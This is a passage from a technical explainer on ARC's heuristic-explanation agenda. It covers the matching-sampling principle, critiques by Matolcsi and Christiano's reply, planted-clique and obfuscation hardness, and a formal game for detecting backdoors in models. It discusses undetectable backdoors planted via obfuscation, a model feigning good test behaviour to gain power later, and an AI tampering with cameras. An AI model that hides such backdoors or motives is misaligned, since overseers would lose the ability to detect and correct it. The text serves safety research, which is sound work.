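- for every setting of the weights θ there is an explanation π whose length is O(|θ|), that is, at most a constant multiple of the length of θ;
- for every ε above zero, G takes θ, π and ε and produces an estimate in time O(Time(M_θ)/ε²), with squared error at most ε² times the variance of the output, and it does so mechanistically.

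The order of these parts matters. G comes before θ, so one estimator has to work for every network of the same architecture, and π has to supply whatever is specific to a particular network. π comes before ε, so the same explanation has to support both rough and precise estimates. "Every setting of the weights" includes weights chosen to make the network as hard to explain as possible. This version sets no limit on how much work it can take to find π, but ARC also has a train-and-explain version that does.

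The limit on length is stricter than in the conjecture for circuits, which allows any polynomial. ARC's practical reason is that it hopes to learn π alongside θ, so updating π should not take much longer than updating θ. Its philosophical reason is that if an object contained far more non-redundant structure than its own description could hold, that would itself be an outrageous coincidence.

G may also rely on π without checking it, unlike the verifier in the conjecture for circuits. ARC imagines an architecture in which every θ gives a completely different random function, and supposes that θ happens to be the setting whose average output is furthest from one half. Nothing in the structure of θ explains this, so ARC lets π assert that the average is unusually extreme. Without relying on such an assertion, G would need about |θ| times as long to compete with sampling. For a network with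 a trillion weights, G would need a trillion times as much computation, which ARC does not expect to be feasible for anyone.

### What "mechanistic" means

Random sampling already meets the requirements on time and error, so the principle would be trivial without the word "mechanistic". ARC has no formal definition of the word. Loosely, an estimator is mechanistic if it deduces the average output from the network's structure, without assuming that untested inputs behave like tested ones. ARC called such estimators heuristic in its 2022 paper.

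Suppose π contains only a crude argument that the average output is 0, and G then runs the network on a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would suggest an average of about 1. A mechanistic estimator should instead return 100/2ⁿ, which is about 8 × 10⁻²⁹ for 100-bit inputs, because the runs establish only those hundred outputs and give no structural reason why the others should be similar. If the network does output 1 on every input, ARC believes that a short explanation of this exists, but G may answer 1 only after receiving it.

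One very simple mechanistic method, mean propagation, estimates how often each gate in a circuit outputs 1, working gate by gate and treating each gate's inputs as independent. For the circuit (*x*₁ AND *x*₂) AND (*x*₂ AND *x*₃), it gives 1/4 for each bracket and 1/16 for the whole. The right answer is 1/8, because the circuit outputs 1 only when all three bits are 1. Mean propagation doesn't account for *x*₂ appearing in both brackets, and an explanation could correct the estimate by including this fact. A more refined method, covariance propagation, models each layer of a network as a multivariate normal distribution to track correlations between pairs of units. Here π could specify which correlations to track when there isn't time to compute them all.

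Since "mechanistic" is undefined, nobody can strictly prove or refute the principle. ARC says its researchers have strong enough opinions about what counts as mechanistic for the principle to guide their work. The argument for it is that if G still does worse than sampling when given π, then π must be missing some of the structure. But this assumes that whenever a network differs from a naive estimate by more than chance would explain, some structure is responsible and π is long enough to describe it. Someone who rejects the no-coincidence principle for circuits therefore has no new reason to accept it for networks.

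### A circuit that uses ten of its hundred bits

ARC illustrates the idea with a circuit that takes 100 bits and returns one bit. Mean propagation estimates its average output as 0.5, but the true average is about 0.49. Sampling about 10,000 runs can detect the difference. If the circuit were a random function, an average of 0.49 would be more than 20 trillion standard deviations from 0.5, so something must account for the difference.

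Shared inputs, like *x*₂ in the circuit above, might account for it. Or perhaps only the first ten bits affect the output. The circuit then has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cases that matter, and it returns 1 in about 502 of them. This isn't surprising, since a random function of ten bits would often be that far from an even split. The explanation π should therefore include the fact that the other 90 bits don't matter, but not the 49%, since there is no further reason for it. G computes the percentage exactly by running all 1,024 cases, whereas sampling would still have a typical error of half a percentage point after 10,000 runs.

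If G has time for only 512 runs, it should try 512 of the cases and count the rest as half 1s and half 0s. If the outputs are random, its typical error is about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for random sampling. ARC expects that there will often be a range of ε like this, where the unstructured part of the computation dominates and even a perfect explanation helps only a little. The principle therefore requires G only to match sampling.

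ARC hopes for much more in practice. Suppose a program for detecting catastrophic outputs raises an alarm only when three conditions all hold. Each condition holds on one input in a million, and the structure of the network shows that they are independent, so the probability of an alarm is 10⁻¹⁸. Someone who knows the structure can estimate this probability by measuring each condition separately, with around three million samples in total, while sampling the alarm directly would take around 10¹⁸. ARC expects trained networks to have a lot of structure, so it expects an estimator that does at least as well as sampling on every network to do far better than sampling on trained ones.

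### Why the questions must be random

The first attempt at the principle has a loophole, because π could simply contain the average output, and G could read it out. In the version that ARC stands behind, the network takes two inputs, a context *c* and a random input *x*. For a chess program, *c* could be a starting position and *x* the random choices that the players make. G has to estimate the average over *x* for a randomly chosen *c*, and the requirement on its error becomes

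E_c[(G(θ, π, *c*, ε) − E_x[M_θ(*c*, *x*)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x[M_θ(*c*, *x*)]].

The explanation has to be fixed before anyone draws *c*. If *c* has 50 bits, there are about 10¹⁵ possible contexts, so a table of all the answers would be about a thousand times as long as a network with a trillion weights. An explanation of the permitted length has to describe something that helps with many questions.

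However, G cannot be accurate for every *c*. The network might run *c* as a program on *x*, and that program could have intricate structure that π does not describe, because π cannot depend on *c*. The requirement therefore covers only the average over contexts. Christiano has since added that someone who picks a very specific question may have to supply about as many extra bits of explanation as it takes to state the question.

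The principle covers any architecture, including a universal machine that treats θ as a program and runs it for up to a million steps. A single estimator would have to work for every program, given an explanation of about the program's length. Such an estimator would also work for all other architectures, because a program can simulate any network. ARC also considers the case in which θ is empty and the context *c* is the program. G then receives no explanation, but it still has to match sampling on average over random programs, and its estimates have to approach the right answer for every program as ε shrinks. G would probably have to search for structure on its own. ARC calls this an "arguably bold" claim.

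### "Barack" followed by "Obama"

So far the inputs have been random bits. Language models are trained on text that people wrote, and nobody has a formula for the distribution of that text. ARC points out that a generative network can turn random bits into realistic inputs, so the principle applies to the two networks together. But the generative network must have learned from real data, and someone then has to explain what it learned.

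David Matolcsi, who worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) from October 2023 to January 2025, thought this was where the project would most likely fail. He left because he had become very skeptical of its plans. He put the chance that its full agenda would work at about zero, while his colleagues usually gave it 10–20%. The center's *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* nevertheless recommends his three posts on the subject.

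Matolcsi's main example is that GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, continues "Barack" with "Obama". In a sense this can be explained: a man of that name won an election in 2008, for political and economic reasons that have causes of their own, and so on back to the Big Bang. None of that history is inside GPT-2, which has only learned that "Obama" usually follows "Barack" in the training data. Matolcsi calls such facts empirical regularities and thinks that no one can or should explain them further by studying the network.

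Once some behavior is allowed to go unexplained, it is hard to say which behavior must be explained. For example, a model might behave well whenever a test prompt asks it to, but only because it has worked out that this will help it gain power later. Detecting such motives is the purpose of ARC's research, and an explanation would not reveal them if it accepted the good behavior as an unexplained regularity.

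The boundary doesn't follow from how simple or deep a fact is, either. Matolcsi imagines a model that has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory connecting the two. By most standards, an explanation that derived both facts from gravity would be better than one that listed them separately. But it would also contain physics that the model has not learned, and searching for such explanations could take far more compute than training did. ARC's answer at the time was that an explanation should contain as much knowledge as the model does. Matolcsi never understood how to make this precise, and he doubted that the requirement was meaningful for small networks, which do not understand anything in the ordinary sense.

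Tool use creates a related difficulty. If a model solves problems by running code, its success depends partly on the Python interpreter, which is not in its weights. If it searches the internet or talks to people, the explanation has to involve web pages and human nature. ARC wants to explain why the model actually succeeds, so an explanation that refers only to the model's beliefs about these things is not enough, because those beliefs may be wrong.

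Matolcsi also doubts the no-coincidence principle for mathematics, though he finds it somewhat plausible. His most worrying case is the Hadamard conjecture, which says that for every multiple of four there is a square grid of that size, filled with 1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. He wrote that mathematicians overwhelmingly expect this to be true, but that he and his colleagues could not find any simple argument for it. ARC therefore has to believe either that the conjecture is false or that it has a simple explanation that everyone has missed.

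In the discussion of Matolcsi's posts, another ARC researcher first suggested that ARC could pursue a more limited goal that left out empirical regularities. On reflection, he conceded that no realistic application could avoid them, because any model worth worrying about will have learned from real data.

### Christiano's reply

Christiano answered in 2026, after returning to ARC, which had by then changed its position. In 2025, ARC had expected to treat some logical facts as inexplicable, such as the rule of thumb that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. Christiano agrees that this was dangerous, since anyone who accepts the queen's value without an explanation might as well accept "the model tells the truth" without one. ARC now holds that everything about a purely computational system needs an explanation. For example, if losing its queen makes a chess program 96.2% less likely to beat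 a particular opponent, an estimator with a good explanation should predict this figure more accurately than someone who plays out a number of games.

The estimator can do this without a reason for every detail. Christiano describes a family of estimators with different computational budgets. The explanation covers the network's structure, and the estimator works through the many unimportant, unstructured details itself, handling more of them as its budget grows. Likewise, in the ten-bit circuit, π gives the structure and G computes the 49%. ARC therefore no longer has to decide in advance which questions about the network should have an explanation.

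Empirical regularities are needed only when the data have an unknown distribution. ARC's plan is to learn facts about that distribution separately, by training something to predict them, and then to take these facts as given while deducing the network's behavior from its weights. One of the facts might be that typing an expression into a calculator gives the correct result, which would deal with the problem of outside tools. Another would be that "Obama" usually follows "Barack". We can compute from GPT-2's weights that the network outputs "Obama" after "Barack", but the weights can't account for this usually being the right continuation.

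The plan treats a model's good behavior in tests differently from the fact that "Obama" follows "Barack". How the model responds to given prompts is a computational fact, so it needs an explanation. Someone could still try to avoid explaining the good behavior by building it into the description of the data, supposing that the world produces prompts at random but discards any on which the model would misbehave. Christiano answers that the learned facts should be as simple as possible. A tiny set of parameters can record that "Obama" follows "Barack", whereas "this model always behaves well when asked" is about as complicated as the model itself. He argues that no learning system would adopt such a complicated hypothesis about its data when a large collection of simple facts would do.

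This removes the vagueness that Matolcsi objected to, but it makes the claim much stronger. ARC can no longer excuse a failure to explain a chess program by saying that the program's habits are empirical regularities. Christiano acknowledges that the agenda now looks more ambitious and that the difficulty has moved to its earlier steps, but he welcomes the change because the claims are now easier to falsify.

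His argument from simplicity depends on the language used to state the facts. An estimator already has the model's weights, and if it may refer to them, "this model behaves well" is much shorter than a list of ordinary facts about text. The statement is complicated only if it has to describe the model from scratch. So the plan needs a rule that facts about the data must not mention the network. Such a rule may be hard to enforce. Christiano expects the learned facts to be predictions of intermediate quantities, and if these include values the network computes as it reads real text, each prediction is about both the text and the network.

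Christiano agrees that work remains in separating what one learns about the data from what one learns by testing the network. ARC also has to decide which of the countless facts about the world to model. It would like to model roughly those the network has learned, and Christiano thinks it would capture at least these if it learned everything about the environment needed to predict the network's loss. ARC has not tested this. Christiano says it could do so fairly quickly once it can explain networks in purely computational settings, and that if the agenda fails, it will probably fail in those settings too.

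Neither side has a full answer for explanations that rely on someone's goals. Matolcsi explains the food on his supermarket's shelves by saying that competent employees have the job of putting it there, although he has no idea where they buy it. He thinks most events in a world full of agents have no other concise explanation. But if an AI system is assigned to keep a diamond safe in a vault, "it is competent and wants the cameras to show a diamond" explains the camera images equally well whether it guards the diamond or tampers with the cameras. The same problem arises if the system hands the job to people or to another AI it has built. Christiano agrees that one would then be uncertain about the new AI, and says that ARC's methods do not guarantee that every later system will be aligned.

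### Explanations that people can understand

Many researchers who study the insides of networks want explanations that people can read. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain networks by the causal steps inside them, can succeed only if another conjecture is true. They call it the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The principle is that people can understand the algorithms a neural network learns when it generalizes, that is, when it uses regularities in its training data to handle new cases.

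ARC's principle could be true even if Explanatory Optimism is false. ARC expects this in general, because it thinks networks contain mathematical structures far too complex for people to understand fully. The reverse is also possible, since people might understand in outline how a network does something but be unable to turn that understanding into an estimate as accurate as sampling. Explanatory Optimism also covers less of the network, because it concerns only the algorithms that generalize. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that a model may have memorized some of its answers or may rely on a collection of faulty heuristics.

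Both approaches connect explanation with compression. For Ayonrinde and Jaburi, we understand a series of observations when we have a shorter description that could reproduce them, and a purely random series is incomprehensible because it has no such description. The 1,024 outputs of the ten-bit circuit are an example. They add that compression alone isn't enough, since a zip file does not obviously help anyone understand the original. In one approach ARC is considering, π would be closer to a zip file, a shorter program that quickly rebuilds θ but that nobody would need to understand. G would then apply to π a method designed for networks that cannot be compressed any further. ARC hopes that any structure that could mislead the estimator would also make it possible to shorten the network.

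Ayonrinde and Jaburi also judge explanations by a different standard from ARC's. They call an explanation faithful if its intermediate steps closely match what the network computes at each layer, and they consider matching final outputs too weak a test. ARC asks whether the explanation leads to accurate estimates on random questions. An explanation could pass ARC's test without following the network's steps, as long as the estimator could derive the right averages from it.

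They also differ on precision. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that one can only interpret a network at a given scale of precision, and they conclude that the best explanation depends on its intended use. A rough explanation may be enough to steer a model, but a guarantee about a safety-critical system needs a much more exact one. In the matching sampling principle, the same π has to work at every level of precision, and the estimator becomes more precise by running for longer.

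Some of Matolcsi's difficulties affect human-readable explanations too. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability to cover only the network, and they note that this may not be enough to explain a larger system in which the network uses tools or works with other agents. Their definition also requires an unbroken chain of causes, which rules out explaining a behavior by its purpose. An account of the vault would therefore have to trace every step from the AI's computations to the picture on the camera, including steps that pass through other people and machines, rather than stop at the AI's goal.

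## The case that explanations can exist and be infeasible to find

Even if the existence claims for circuits and networks are true, the search for explanations may fail. *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), divides ARC's plan into defining explanations, finding them and using them. It calls finding them the natural candidate for the main technical risk, because ARC had no simple reason to think this step was feasible.

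Factoring shows that a short explanation can be infeasible to recover. But composite numbers are common, so it is hardly a coincidence when a number is composite. Two other constructions are closer to the case of neural networks. People can take a random graph and hide in it a pattern that would almost never arise by chance, and they can rewrite a program so that it behaves the same but its workings are unreadable.

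### A clique hidden in a random graph

A random graph can be pictured as a million people (the vertices), with a coin toss for each pair deciding whether the two know each other (an edge). A clique is a group of people who all know one another. The standard estimate for the largest clique among *n* people, 2 log₂ *n*, gives about 40, but it is accurate only for much larger graphs. Calculated directly, the expected number of cliques is about 130 for groups of 33 people and only about 1/2,200 for groups of 34, so the largest clique almost certainly has 33 members.

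Suppose someone picks 200 of these people at random and introduces them all to one another. Coin tosses would almost certainly not have produced a clique this large, since the expected number of 200-person cliques in the original graph is below 10⁻⁵¹⁶⁵. A list of the 200 members explains the surprise. The list takes about 4,000 bits, compared with 500 billion for the whole graph, and a verifier can check it by looking up 19,900 pairs. The existence claim is therefore trivially true for this property, and the only difficulty is finding the list.

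The introductions give each member about 100 new acquaintances, because each already knew about half of the other 199. This gain is hard to notice because the number of people each person knows varies by chance, with a standard deviation of 500. In a clique of 1,000, each member would gain about 500, or one standard deviation. This is roughly why fast methods start to work when the clique has about √*n* members.

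Kunisky and Mao (2026), in *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques*, review the known methods. An algorithm that Deshpande and Montanari published in 2015 finds cliques down to 0.61√*n*, or about 610 people here, in little more time than it takes to read the graph. Smaller cliques take longer. To find one, we can guess a few members and keep only the people who know all of them. Each correct guess halves the crowd but leaves the rest of the clique in it. After four correct guesses, 196 members remain in a crowd of about 62,500, where Deshpande and Montanari's algorithm can find cliques as small as about 150. Four people picked at random all belong to the clique about once in 6 × 10¹⁴ tries, so the search takes around *n*⁴ = 10²⁴ steps.

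Kunisky and Mao's algorithms take about *n*^3.25 steps for a clique of this relative size, or 3 × 10¹⁹ steps here if we ignore constant factors, which may be large. Known polynomial-time methods can therefore find a planted clique of 200 among a million people, though this takes a lot of computation.

The conjectured barrier appears as the graph grows. The clique of 200 has about *n*^0.38 members. If we keep that exponent and square the number of people, the crowd grows to 10¹² and the clique to 40,000, but √*n* grows to a million. The guessing method now needs eight correct guesses and about *n*⁶ = 10⁷² steps. The exponent in the number of steps keeps rising with the size of the graph, so no fixed power of *n* bounds the method's running time. Most researchers believe that every polynomial-time algorithm fails here. The usual conjecture is that, for any fixed ε above zero, none can detect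 or recover a planted clique of at most *n*^(1/2 − ε) members.

### How strong the evidence is

Nobody has proved this conjecture, even assuming P ≠ NP. As *The Landscape of the Planted Clique Problem* (2019) notes, there is no NP-hardness result for recovering small planted cliques. The evidence for the conjecture is decades of failed attempts to find an efficient algorithm, and proofs that particular families of algorithms cannot succeed. Kunisky and Mao list several, including certain random searches, methods that use only statistical averages, and methods based on low-degree polynomials. Researchers have also shown that if the conjecture holds, some other problems of finding hidden structure in data are hard too, such as detecting communities in a network.

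The hardness is also milder than cryptographers usually want. Angelini (2018), in *Parallel Tempering for the planted clique problem*, points out that exhaustive search takes about exp(*c* log² *n*) steps for some constant *c*, which is more than any polynomial but far less than exponential. This is because the search only has to find a clique slightly larger than chance would produce and then extend it. In Angelini's simulations, parallel tempering, a method from physics, found hidden solutions in polynomial time at the sizes she tested, and she thinks it may do so for planted cliques generally. Such simulations are weak evidence about how running time grows, because at moderate sizes a slowly rising exponent is hard to tell from a fixed one.

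Another difference is that engineers can see that a trained network has low loss, but if the planted clique conjecture is true, no efficient test can detect a small planted clique, so nobody would know that the graph needed explaining. A closer analogy would be an object whose behavior anyone can observe but whose workings somebody has hidden.

### Rewriting a program to hide how it works

An obfuscator takes a circuit and some random bits, and produces a new circuit that computes the same function. Indistinguishability obfuscation adds the security requirement that no polynomial-time algorithm can tell apart the obfuscated versions of two circuits that have the same length and compute the same function, except with a negligible advantage over guessing.

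This guarantee only hides which of two equivalent programs somebody started from, but that can be enough to hide a secret. For example, suppose two circuits each take a pair of 1,024-bit numbers and output 1 when their product is a certain RSA modulus *N*. The multiplying circuit computes the product and compares it with *N*. The lookup circuit contains the two prime factors of *N* and checks whether the inputs are those primes, in either order. Somebody pads the shorter circuit until the lengths match, then publishes an obfuscated version of the lookup circuit.

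If an efficient algorithm could extract the primes from the published circuit, it would have to succeed about as often on the obfuscated multiplying circuit. Otherwise, its success rate would reveal which circuit was the source. But anyone can build and obfuscate the multiplying circuit from *N* alone, so the algorithm would be a fast way to factor *N*. If factoring is hard, no efficient algorithm can extract the primes from the published circuit, even though they are written into its source.

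Barak and colleagues began the study of indistinguishability obfuscation in 2001. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, showed how to build an efficient obfuscator from four assumptions:

- a standard problem about elliptic-curve groups that have a special pairing operation is hard;
- it is hard to solve large systems of linear equations when every equation contains a small error;
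- it is hard to solve such systems when most equations are exact and a few are completely wrong;
- there is a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random string into a longer one that looks random, so simple that each output bit depends on a fixed number of input bits.

All four assumptions must hold even against attackers who can spend somewhat more than polynomial time. A large quantum computer would break the elliptic-curve assumption. If any of the four assumptions fails, this construction loses its security guarantee, but another obfuscator might still be secure.

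An indistinguishability obfuscator does not by itself make anything hard to find. If P = NP, an efficient obfuscator could replace each circuit with the alphabetically first circuit of the same length that computes the same function. Equivalent circuits of equal length would then become identical, which satisfies the definition, but factoring would be easy and one-way functions would not exist. Hardness results based on obfuscation therefore usually assume one-way functions as well.

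### Why obfuscation leaves the existence claim standing

Obfuscated circuits are not counterexamples to the Alignment Research Center's conjecture, although they look like them. A circuit may have the property P for a simple reason, and an obfuscator can hide that reason among many random-looking gates. The conjecture requires only that a short explanation exist, and the person who ran the obfuscator has one. The following derivation does not come from a published source, but it uses little beyond the definitions.

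Let S be the source circuit, *r* the random bits and O the obfuscator, so that the circuit everyone sees is *C* = O(S, *r*). Suppose that S has P, and that a verifier V accepts S when given the explanation π_S. For *C*, take the string

π = (S, *r*, π_S).

A new verifier V′ reads *C* and π, and does two things:

1. It runs O on S and *r*, and rejects unless the result is *C*, gate for gate.
2. It runs V on S and π_S, and accepts if V accepts.

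V′ runs in polynomial time because O and V do. The string is short enough because *r* cannot be longer than O's running time, and S is normally shorter than the circuit that O makes from it. O never changes the function a circuit computes, so if S has P, *C* has it too. For example, S might apply a NOT gate to every bit. Its obfuscated version could have a million gates in which nobody can see the pattern, but π would still consist of the NOT gates, the random bits and the one-line reason why S has P.

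If a circuit was obfuscated with an obfuscator that is not built into V′, π can include the obfuscator's code and a proof that it always preserves the function. Each further round of obfuscation adds only one more layer to π. So a cryptographer cannot refute the existence claim just by obfuscating circuits that have short explanations. A refutation would need circuits for which even the designer has no short explanation.

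None of this helps someone who has only *C*. In the RSA example, a π that identified the lookup circuit as the source would contain the prime factors of *N*, so finding it would mean factoring *N*.

### Two caveats about circuits and verifiers

The derivation does not exactly fit ARC's conjecture, which is about reversible circuits, because the usual obfuscators produce ordinary ones. Rewriting an ordinary circuit with reversible gates generally requires extra wires for intermediate results, and ARC's format provides none. One could insert an obfuscated circuit into ARC's coNP-hardness construction, but V may accept every circuit made that way without needing any information about the source.

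*Towards General-Purpose Program Obfuscation via Local Mixing*, by Canetti, Chamon and colleagues, explores a way to obfuscate reversible circuits directly, by making many small random changes that each preserve the circuit's function. For this kind of obfuscator, *r* amounts to a log of the changes, and V′ would replay the log from the source to *C*.

The other caveat is that V′ must reject 99% of random circuits, and it might accept too many if O could output all of them. A simple count rules this out when S and *r* are short. If together they take at most 5,000 bits, O has fewer than 2⁵⁰⁰¹ possible outputs from them. For *n* = 10, a circuit drawn from ARC's distribution has 1,000 gates with 40,320 choices each, so no single circuit has probability above 2⁻¹⁵²⁹⁹, and all these outputs together make up less than 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ of random circuits.

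When *r* is longer than the description of *C*, the counting argument no longer applies, and V′ can fail completely. For example, V might accept any circuit with unusual proportions of gates, as Hilton suggested. Adding thousands of pairs of NOT gates that cancel out to a random circuit would make its proportions unusual, so V would accept the padded circuit. A series of small changes that preserve the function can then delete the pairs and restore the original circuit. Given the padded circuit as S and the deletions as *r*, V′ would accept the original, and almost every other random circuit in the same way.

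V′ can avoid this by requiring S and *r* together to be shorter than *C* by a safe margin. Designers can meet this condition by stretching a short random seed with a pseudorandom generator instead of using long random strings. But the conjecture covers every circuit with P, including obfuscated ones made from long random strings, and the derivation does not show whether all of those have acceptable explanations.

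V might still accept them for a simpler reason, such as a rigid layout that the obfuscator gives all its outputs and that random circuits almost never have. Such an explanation would be easy to find, but it would not show what the circuit does or why. So obfuscation does not make it infeasible to find some string that a lenient verifier accepts, but it does hide the information that distinguishes one possible source from another. People need that information if one source is safe and the other is not.

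### A game between an attacker and a defender

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a case in which that information matters. A backdoor is a change that makes a model behave differently on inputs that activate a secret trigger, but normally on almost all other inputs.

Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains certain kinds of model can plant a backdoor that no efficient inspection detects, even with access to the weights. Kalavasis and colleagues proved in 2024 that, if indistinguishability obfuscation and other standard cryptographic tools exist, a backdoor in an obfuscated neural network can be equally undetectable. In both results, the defender examines the model without being given a particular input. Christiano and his coauthors consider the easier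 task of deciding whether a given input triggers the backdoor.

They define the task as a game about a class F of functions that take *n* bits and return 0 or 1:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a probability distribution over inputs and an original function *f* from F.
2. A random draw from that distribution fixes the trigger *x**.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f** from F. It must disagree with *f* on *x**, but on no more than a share ε of inputs drawn from the distribution.
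4. With equal probability, the defender receives either *f* and a fresh random input, or *f** and *x**, and has to say which.

The defender sees the full description of the function and can run it on random inputs. The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, whereas guessing wins half the time.

The game is winnable because the trigger is random. If attackers could choose the trigger, they could take two functions that differ on a single input and use that input as the trigger. The defender would then have no way to tell which function was the original and which was the altered copy.

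The order of the steps matters for a similar reason. Suppose that each function in F returns 1 on exactly one input. If the attacker has to choose *f* before seeing *x**, then *f** will almost always have to return 1 on *x**, and the defender can flag any input that gives 1. But an attacker who saw *x** first could remove a backdoor instead of adding one, by choosing the *f* that returns 1 on *x** and an *f** that returns 1 on some other random input. The defender would then receive a function and a random input unrelated to the one where it returns 1, whether the function was *f* or *f**, and could do no better than guess.

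### What a defender with unlimited time can do

If the defender has unlimited computing time, the outcome depends almost entirely on how flexible the class F is, as measured by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs to which functions in the class can assign 0s and 1s in every possible way. The class of functions that return 1 on exactly one input has VC dimension 1, because none of its functions returns 1 on two inputs.

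Christiano and colleagues prove that the best possible confidence is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC(F) × ε)),

where Θ hides a constant factor. The defender can therefore win almost every time exactly when ε is much smaller than 1/VC(F).

To win, the defender tries to predict what the original function would have returned on the given input. The defender runs the received function on a batch of random inputs, applies a known learning method to the results to make the prediction, and compares it with the received function's actual output on the given input. The prediction can be wrong if the batch includes an input on which *f* and *f** disagree, so the batch must not be too large. The defender therefore repeats the procedure with many independent batches. If most predictions differ from the actual output, the input is probably the trigger.

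Suppose the VC dimension is 1,000 and ε is one in a million. The proof uses batches of about 1/(5ε) = 200,000 inputs, so about one batch in five contains a disagreement, which is too few to decide the vote. The learning method's own error rate is at most 1,000/200,000, or 0.5%. If the number of batches is large enough, the defender wins at least 98.5% of the time, a figure that allows for the ways the method's errors can combine.

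The bound is also tight up to a constant. An attacker can use the uniform distribution over a set of inputs that F shatters. Since F contains every labeling of the set, changing the label of *x** gives another function in the class, and the labels of the other inputs give no evidence of the change.

According to the Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, the VC dimension of a neural network is similar to its number of parameters. For a network with a trillion weights, ε would then have to be well below one in a trillion. ARC considers this assumption reasonable if the training set grows in proportion to the network, because more frequent disagreements would show up in training. But the learning method in the proof takes exponential time, so the theorem is not a practical defense.

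### Defending can be easier than learning

Polynomial-time defenders need a faster way to predict the original function. A class is efficiently PAC-learnable ("probably approximately correct") if a polynomial-time algorithm can, with high probability, learn a good approximation to any function in the class from random examples, for any distribution of inputs. If F is efficiently PAC-learnable, the defender can replace the slow algorithm with this one and keep the majority vote. Every efficiently learnable class is therefore efficiently defendable, meaning that a polynomial-time defender can win with any desired confidence once ε is below some inverse polynomial.

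The converse is false. Christiano and colleagues consider a class of 2ⁿ random functions. Two of them almost always differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no valid *f** to choose, and the defender wins by accepting everything. Learning fails because an efficient algorithm cannot predict a random function. They then make the attacker's task possible by allowing a function's value to be changed on one input, with the change written openly in the function's description. The attacker can now create a backdoor, but the defender can find it by reading the description.

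Random functions of this kind take exponential space to store unless everyone has access to a shared random oracle. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that pseudorandom functions could replace them if one-way functions exist. The example would still be artificial. They could not name a natural class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable, though they proposed circuits of logarithmic depth as a candidate.

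### Circuits that no efficient defender can protect

If one-way functions and an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator exist, the attacker wins against every polynomial-time defender when F contains all polynomial-size circuits. The original and backdoored circuits disagree only on *x**, so ε is 2⁻ⁿ, but no polynomial-time method can do noticeably better than guessing.

The proof relies on a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its secret key. One-way functions are enough to build a version with "puncturable" keys. Anyone with the key *K* can make a punctured key that computes the function everywhere except at *x** and gives no usable information about the value there. The original circuit *f* is an obfuscated circuit containing *K*, and the backdoored circuit *f** is an obfuscated circuit containing the punctured key and the wrong answer for *x**.

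To compare *f* and *f**, the proof uses a third circuit, which contains the punctured key and the right answer for *x**. This circuit computes the same function as *f*, so the obfuscator makes the two indistinguishable. The third circuit differs from *f** in one stored bit, but nobody who has only the punctured key can tell the right bit from the wrong one. Since no efficient test can distinguish either *f* or *f** from the third circuit, none can distinguish *f* from *f**.

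A defender with unlimited computing time would almost always beat this attacker. The VC dimension of a class cannot exceed the number of bits needed to describe one of its functions, because shattering *d* inputs requires 2^*d* different functions. For circuits of polynomial size, the VC dimension is therefore at most polynomial in *n*, and 2⁻ⁿ is far smaller than the inverse of that dimension. The defender has enough information in principle to identify the trigger and lacks only the computing time.

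The attacker also has a short explanation. Christiano and colleagues point out that a defender with the original key *K* could easily detect the trigger by computing the pseudorandom function on the given input and checking whether the circuit returns the same bit. By the derivation above, the attacker could even prove where *f** came from by handing over its source and the random bits. So for these circuits, an explanation exists that would settle the question immediately, but under the two assumptions, no polynomial-time defender who starts from the circuit and the input can obtain it or anything else that would settle the question.

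This is stronger in one way than the planted clique example, where someone has to search the whole graph for a clique. Here the defender already knows which input is suspect and has to answer only one yes-or-no question about it.

### Decision trees

Some classes of functions are too simple to hide a backdoor. A decision tree reads one input bit at a time and branches on its value until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. Christiano and colleagues show that when inputs are uniformly random and the tree has polynomially many leaves, the defender can win by following the given input to its leaf and checking how deep the leaf is. This takes no longer than evaluating the tree once.

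To see why, suppose trees have at most 1,000 leaves and the attacker is limited to ε = 2⁻⁴⁰. A random input reaches a given leaf at depth 20 with probability 2⁻²⁰, and deeper leaves are less likely, so the chance of reaching any leaf at depth 20 or more is at most 1,000 × 2⁻²⁰, or about 0.1%. A defender who flags every input that goes this deep will rarely raise a false alarm on the original tree.

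Suppose the trigger reaches depth *a* in the original tree and depth *b* in the backdoored one. The two paths together fix at most *a* + *b* bits. Every input that shares those bits follows the same two paths, so the trees disagree on at least a 2^−(*a* + *b*) share of inputs. This means *a* + *b* must be at least 40. Because the trigger is random, *a* is below 20 about 99.9% of the time. In those cases *b* is above 20, and the defender flags the trigger.

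This method examines how the tree arrived at its answer, without running it on any other input. Christiano and colleagues call such defenses mechanistic and would like similar ones for richer classes. One obvious approach, checking whether the trigger gives any gate an unusual combination of inputs, fails even for Boolean formulas. Thomas Read found a formula with a backdoor on a single input in which every gate receives every combination at least one-eighth of the time on random inputs, so no combination is unusual. The backdoor becomes visible only after somebody rewrites the formula in a simpler equivalent form. A general defense would have to find such rewritings, and indistinguishability obfuscation would prevent this for circuits.

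### Somebody has to choose the object

In each of these constructions, a person chooses the object and knows its secret. They choose the clique's vertices, obfuscate a source program they already have, or pick *f* and *f** to defeat the defender. The theorems show that some objects would defeat any efficient method of explanation that starts from the finished object. They don't show how often such objects arise when nobody is trying to make them.

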